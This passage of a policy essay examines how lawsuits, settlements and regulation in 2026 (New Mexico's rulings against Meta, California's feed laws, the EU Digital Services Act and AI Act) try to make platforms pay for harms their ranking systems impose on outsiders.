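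Rules set in advance don't depend on anyone suing, but a regulator that forbids or requires a particular design must know which design does the harm, and companies usually know more about that than regulators do. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better when regulators lack this knowledge, while rules work better when victims are unlikely to sue or the company couldn't afford to pay them. Both arguments apply to engagement-based ranking, since the company knows far more than any regulator and its victims are scattered and so less likely to sue. That may be why American states are using lawsuits and legislation at the same time.

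When people bargain over harm, they measure it themselves, and they know their own losses. But the residents of Piscataway had nothing to withhold from the navigation companies, so they had no bargaining power.

### The factory comparison in New Mexico

On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in Santa Fe that Meta had created a public nuisance. States have traditionally brought this claim against people who damage something everyone shares, for example by blocking a road or polluting a river. Biedscheid compared Facebook and Instagram to a factory that pollutes the public's air. According to Reuters, he wrote that the platforms' harmful effects on children "do not stay contained by its platforms" and become a burden on families, schools, hospitals and the police. Economists would call this burden a negative externality, because a school that hires another counsellor had no say in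 how Instagram ranks posts.

The claim suits this kind of harm because the state has to show that the platforms contributed to harm across New Mexico, but doesn't have to trace each teenager's depression to Instagram. Meta replied that it hadn't interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, and that the case didn't account for the other apps young people use. The second objection is stronger, because if the same teenagers also spend hours on TikTok, TikTok should pay part of the bill.

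Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that $420 million of this is for treatment, $90 million for screening and assessment, and $33 million for prevention and awareness. The remaining $24 million pays for referrals and oversight.

He also ordered changes that will last five years. According to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), Meta must limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. It must stop sending them notifications overnight and during school days, hide the number of likes on their posts, and report to the court twice a year. Its chatbots may not have romantic or sexualised conversations with children in the state.

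Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its algorithm. He rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the whole case. That 1996 federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the state was challenging Meta's features instead. But when deciding remedies, he concluded that ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay could conflict with Section 230 and with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He was also concerned about harming Meta's competitive position. He refused to order stricter age checks because a 1998 law on children's privacy prevented him from making Meta collect the data, and he said the solution was up to legislators.

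Meta therefore has to pay for the effects of features that the judge found harmful, but it can keep using them. The payment doesn't rise if next year's ranking system does more damage, so it gives Meta little reason to change the system's objective, beyond the fear of another lawsuit. The 90-hour cap acts more directly because it limits how much each teenager can add to the objective.

### What the amounts are based on

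Meta's other large cases in 2026 show how loosely a payment can be connected to harm.

| Case | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million | Maximum penalty for each of 75,000 breaches of consumer law |
| Los Angeles jury, March (Meta and YouTube) | $6 million | $3 million for one woman's injuries and $3 million as punishment |
| New Mexico judge, August | $567 million | Treatment and prevention across the state |
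| Settlement with the states, August | Up to about $17 billion | Negotiation |
| New Mexico privacy case, October | $25 billion | Over 43 million breaches of consumer law, with a large reduction |

The Los Angeles jury came closest to measuring harm. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing apps that had injured a young woman known as K.G.M. when she was a child. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, Section 230 did not protect the companies because her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than the posts on them. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, doubling the award is right if about half of the people with similar injuries sue and win. About 1,600 plaintiffs are part of the same group of cases, but nobody knows how many people were injured.

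The $25 billion penalty against Meta is at the other extreme. It concerns Facebook's statements about privacy and content moderation, in a case that grew out of the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of users' data. Judge Francis Mathew said state law justified more than $219 billion but reduced the penalty to less than $600 for each breach, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). Meta's lawyer objected that the jury hadn't found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, as Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports. A penalty for each breach doesn't require proof of individual harm, but it can be far above or below the real cost of the harm.

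Higher courts could still undo most of this. Meta and Google are appealing the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta has said it will appeal both of the larger New Mexico judgments. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal over the $567 million to take months or years and said he would ask for payment in the meantime. In August, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed an early appeal by Meta because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company can therefore face a trial, and have its internal documents shown there, before an appeals court decides whether Section 230 protects it.

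Meta settled with the states on August 26, in the second week of such a trial. Because the attorneys general negotiated as one group for millions of people and could offer to drop their lawsuit, they reached a bargain like the one that Piscataway's residents couldn't. The settlement limits under-18s to two hours a day by default and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will have wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the states.

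Part of the deal depends on Meta's rivals. The daily limit drops to one hour if the other large platforms accept similar terms. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that about $5.3 billion is payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt certain measures and make matching payments. Neither had joined by early November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026), which leaves about $12 billion payable. These conditions address the navigation company's problem, since a platform that restrains itself alone can lose users to the others, whereas a tax or a law would apply to all of them at once.

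Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the sum "hardly a body blow" in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta's profit in the previous quarter was about $16 billion. At that rate, the full $17 billion spread over ten years is less than 3% of annual profit.

The default settings may matter more than the money. Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalised, but an optional feature may have little effect. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, according to an internal document at the trial.

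### Can a law change the feed itself?

California's legislature had already tried to do what Biedscheid thought a court couldn't. Its SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from their data, unless a parent gives verified consent. Even with consent, the feed is limited to one hour a day by default until the parent changes the limit (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

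In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let the feed rules take effect and blocked only a provision on hiding like counts. According to the privacy group EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Meta later agreed in the settlement to hide like counts from under-18s, which the state had not achieved through the blocked provision.

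Meta, TikTok and YouTube then argued that choosing posts for each user is free speech, much like a newspaper choosing its stories. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while their case continued. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to remove posts about self-harm reflects a value judgement. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A platform shows a user cat videos because its model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors have judged cats to be good.

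The comparison to a mirror is doubtful because Twitter's ranking chose political posts that its readers didn't particularly want. Even if a model does the predicting, people at the company also make a value judgement when they decide how much a reply or a complaint counts.

This criticism helps the companies on free speech but may hurt them on Section 230. If a feed is the company's own speech, the company can't easily claim to be only passing on other people's speech. A different federal appeals court accepted that reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which let a mother sue after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. Meta now makes both arguments in its challenge to a newer California law, defending its "editorial judgment" about displaying "billions of posts of third-party speech", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media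 companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

Davila also declined to suspend SB 976 during the appeal, because the companies hadn't shown that obeying it would do them irreparable harm (MLex (2026)). The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the case next spring. Davila's and Biedscheid's rulings suggest different answers on whether the state can regulate a personalised feed, but neither judge's view binds the other, and Davila was reviewing a statute while Biedscheid was writing a court order.

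The newer law, AB 1709, bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from January 1, 2027, even with a parent's consent. Meta, Google and TikTok sued on November 4. On December 3 the state's lawyers told a judge that California would not delay enforcement, arguing that the companies had waited too long to sue (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

### Scam advertisements in Germany

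A German court went further on September 17, 2026, when it held Meta liable for fraudulent investment advertisements that used a business's logo and pictures of its founder without permission. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform isn't liable for illegal content from other people if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly once it finds out. The judges decided that Meta lost this protection because it controlled advertisements through its algorithms and advertising practices. They relied on a ruling by the EU's highest court that a platform could lose the protection if its algorithms determine what to show and in what order.

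Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that this punishes ranking itself. She argues that algorithms run automatically, so treating ranking as proof of knowledge would in effect require a platform to know about every illegal item on its service. Johnson, who writes for a technology policy think tank, expects platforms to rank less in response, leaving users with irrelevant advertisements and making it harder for small businesses to find customers. She also thinks the law should pursue the fraudsters.

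The objection works against a general rule that anyone who ranks is liable, but it is much weaker against Meta, whose own software rated advertisers for fraud. The fraudsters are also hard to pursue when Meta's own chain of agencies in China hid who they were. A court could instead base liability on a platform's fraud ratings, so that a platform that sold space to an advertiser it had rated 94% likely to be a fraudster would have to pay the advertiser's victims. But such a rule would give companies a reason to stop rating advertisers, so it would also have to require them to check advertisers for fraud.

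### European duties to look for harm

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their design, ranking and advertising create. These risks include damage to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being, so the assessment must consider harm to people who never use the service. The platform must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

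This approach makes the company that holds the data responsible for finding the harm. But the company also judges how serious its own risks are, and the Commission then has to prove that the company judged badly.

Enforcement against addictive design has been slow. The Commission opened its investigation of the main TikTok app in February 2024 and took until February 2026 to reach a preliminary finding that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. The finding is a formal accusation and carries no fine, and TikTok rejected it. The Commission suggested changing the recommendation system, which Biedscheid thought he couldn't order. The case against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos, moved much faster. The Commission challenged the app in 2024, and within months TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the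 rewards from the EU.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to report serious incidents to the authorities, whether or not the victim used the system. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

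Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In practice, this also delays the duty to report incidents involving those systems. That duty would mostly not cover navigation apps and social media feeds anyway.

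Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a victim such as Hugging Face might still not learn whose agents had attacked it. The duty may not cover a model that a company is only testing internally. The reports can supply the evidence of causation that a lawsuit needs, though they don't themselves make anyone pay.

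### When outsiders act for themselves

People affected by a system can also push back without a court or the operator's help. Kulynych and colleagues' "protective optimization technologies" change what the system sees, so that its own optimisation leads somewhere less harmful. Kulynych and colleagues tested the idea on a map of Leonia. The town can't edit the app, but it can slow its own streets with lower speed limits, stop signs or speed bumps until the highway is quicker. Their program finds the cheapest streets to slow:

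minimise Σ c(x,y)·μ(x,y), subject to t(e) ≥ t* for every route e through town

Here μ is 1 if the town slows the stretch of road from x to y and 0 if it doesn't, c is the cost of slowing it, t(e) is the time a route takes after the changes, and t* is the time on the highway.

Without changes, the model sends drivers through Leonia once highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. If the town can make each stretch take up to 25% longer, that threshold falls to 26 miles an hour, and with up to 75% it falls to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, allowing increases of up to 75% lowers the threshold from 16 miles an hour to under 10.

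Residents can use the method without anyone's permission and without estimating their losses, since they decide for themselves what is worth changing. But it fails on the mornings when the highway is slowest. Residents and ambulances have to use the slower streets every day, and the diverted cars may go to the next town. Kulynych and colleagues accept that some of these technologies will only shift harm.

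Other techniques need many people to take part. AdNauseam, a browser tool, clicks on every advertisement to make the data useless to advertisers, but one person's clicks would hardly be noticed. Some techniques also hurt other outsiders. Software that rewrites a résumé to pass an automated screen may help an applicant whom the screen treats unfairly, but hurt an equally good applicant who doesn't have it. Victims also have to find out that a system is harming them, which rejected job applicants often can't.

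### Harms nobody can trace, over-blocking and small firms

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so California's supreme court let them seek damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. A judge could similarly divide the cost of teenagers' treatment among the platforms by the hours teenagers spend on each. Dividing the cost would be harder for web crawlers that disguise their origin, or for agents whose owners nobody can identify, because there is no reliable record of each operator's share.

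Heavy liability can also make operators remove too much. Meta bans advertisers only when its systems are at least 95% certain they are committing fraud. If a law reversed the priorities behind that threshold, Meta would ban every advertiser rated above 5%. Of 100 advertisers rated at 6%, it would remove about six fraudsters and 94 honest businesses, if the ratings are accurate. In 2018 Congress removed some of Section 230's protection from sites that facilitate prostitution, and within days the classifieds site Craigslist closed its personals section.

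California's age rules have a related problem, because a platform has to check adults too in order to identify children. Silberling's *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law* reports the objections of Rindala Alajaji of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who says AB 1709 forces platforms to collect more information from every user and cuts young people off from useful material. Adults who lose their anonymity are outsiders to a law written for children, so the remedy creates its own externality.

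Small firms find fixed compliance costs harder to bear. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, estimates that the EU's 2018 data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new apps entering it. Some of the lost apps may have depended on the data collection that the law was meant to curb. The DSA avoids most of this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to services with more than 45 million users, though a smaller navigation app can still congest a street by routing drivers down it.

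### Has any measure reduced harm?

The clearest success is a charge on something easy to count, vehicles entering central Stockholm. During a trial in the first half of 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, according to Jonas Eliasson's *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014). Traffic rose again after the trial and fell when the charge returned in 2007. The charge applied to all drivers, whether or not an app had sent them.

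For social media, the best evidence comes from a German law that took full effect in 2018. It required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, compared places with more and less far-right activity on Facebook. Posts about refugees became less hateful, and attacks on refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use. The effect is small, but it reduced harm to people who may never have used Facebook. The law targeted illegal posts, so the study doesn't show that regulating a ranking objective would have the same effect.

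The 2026 judgments and California's feed rules are too recent to have produced comparable evidence. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began in December 2025, and the regulator reported the next month that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since they can open new accounts or move to services the ban doesn't cover.
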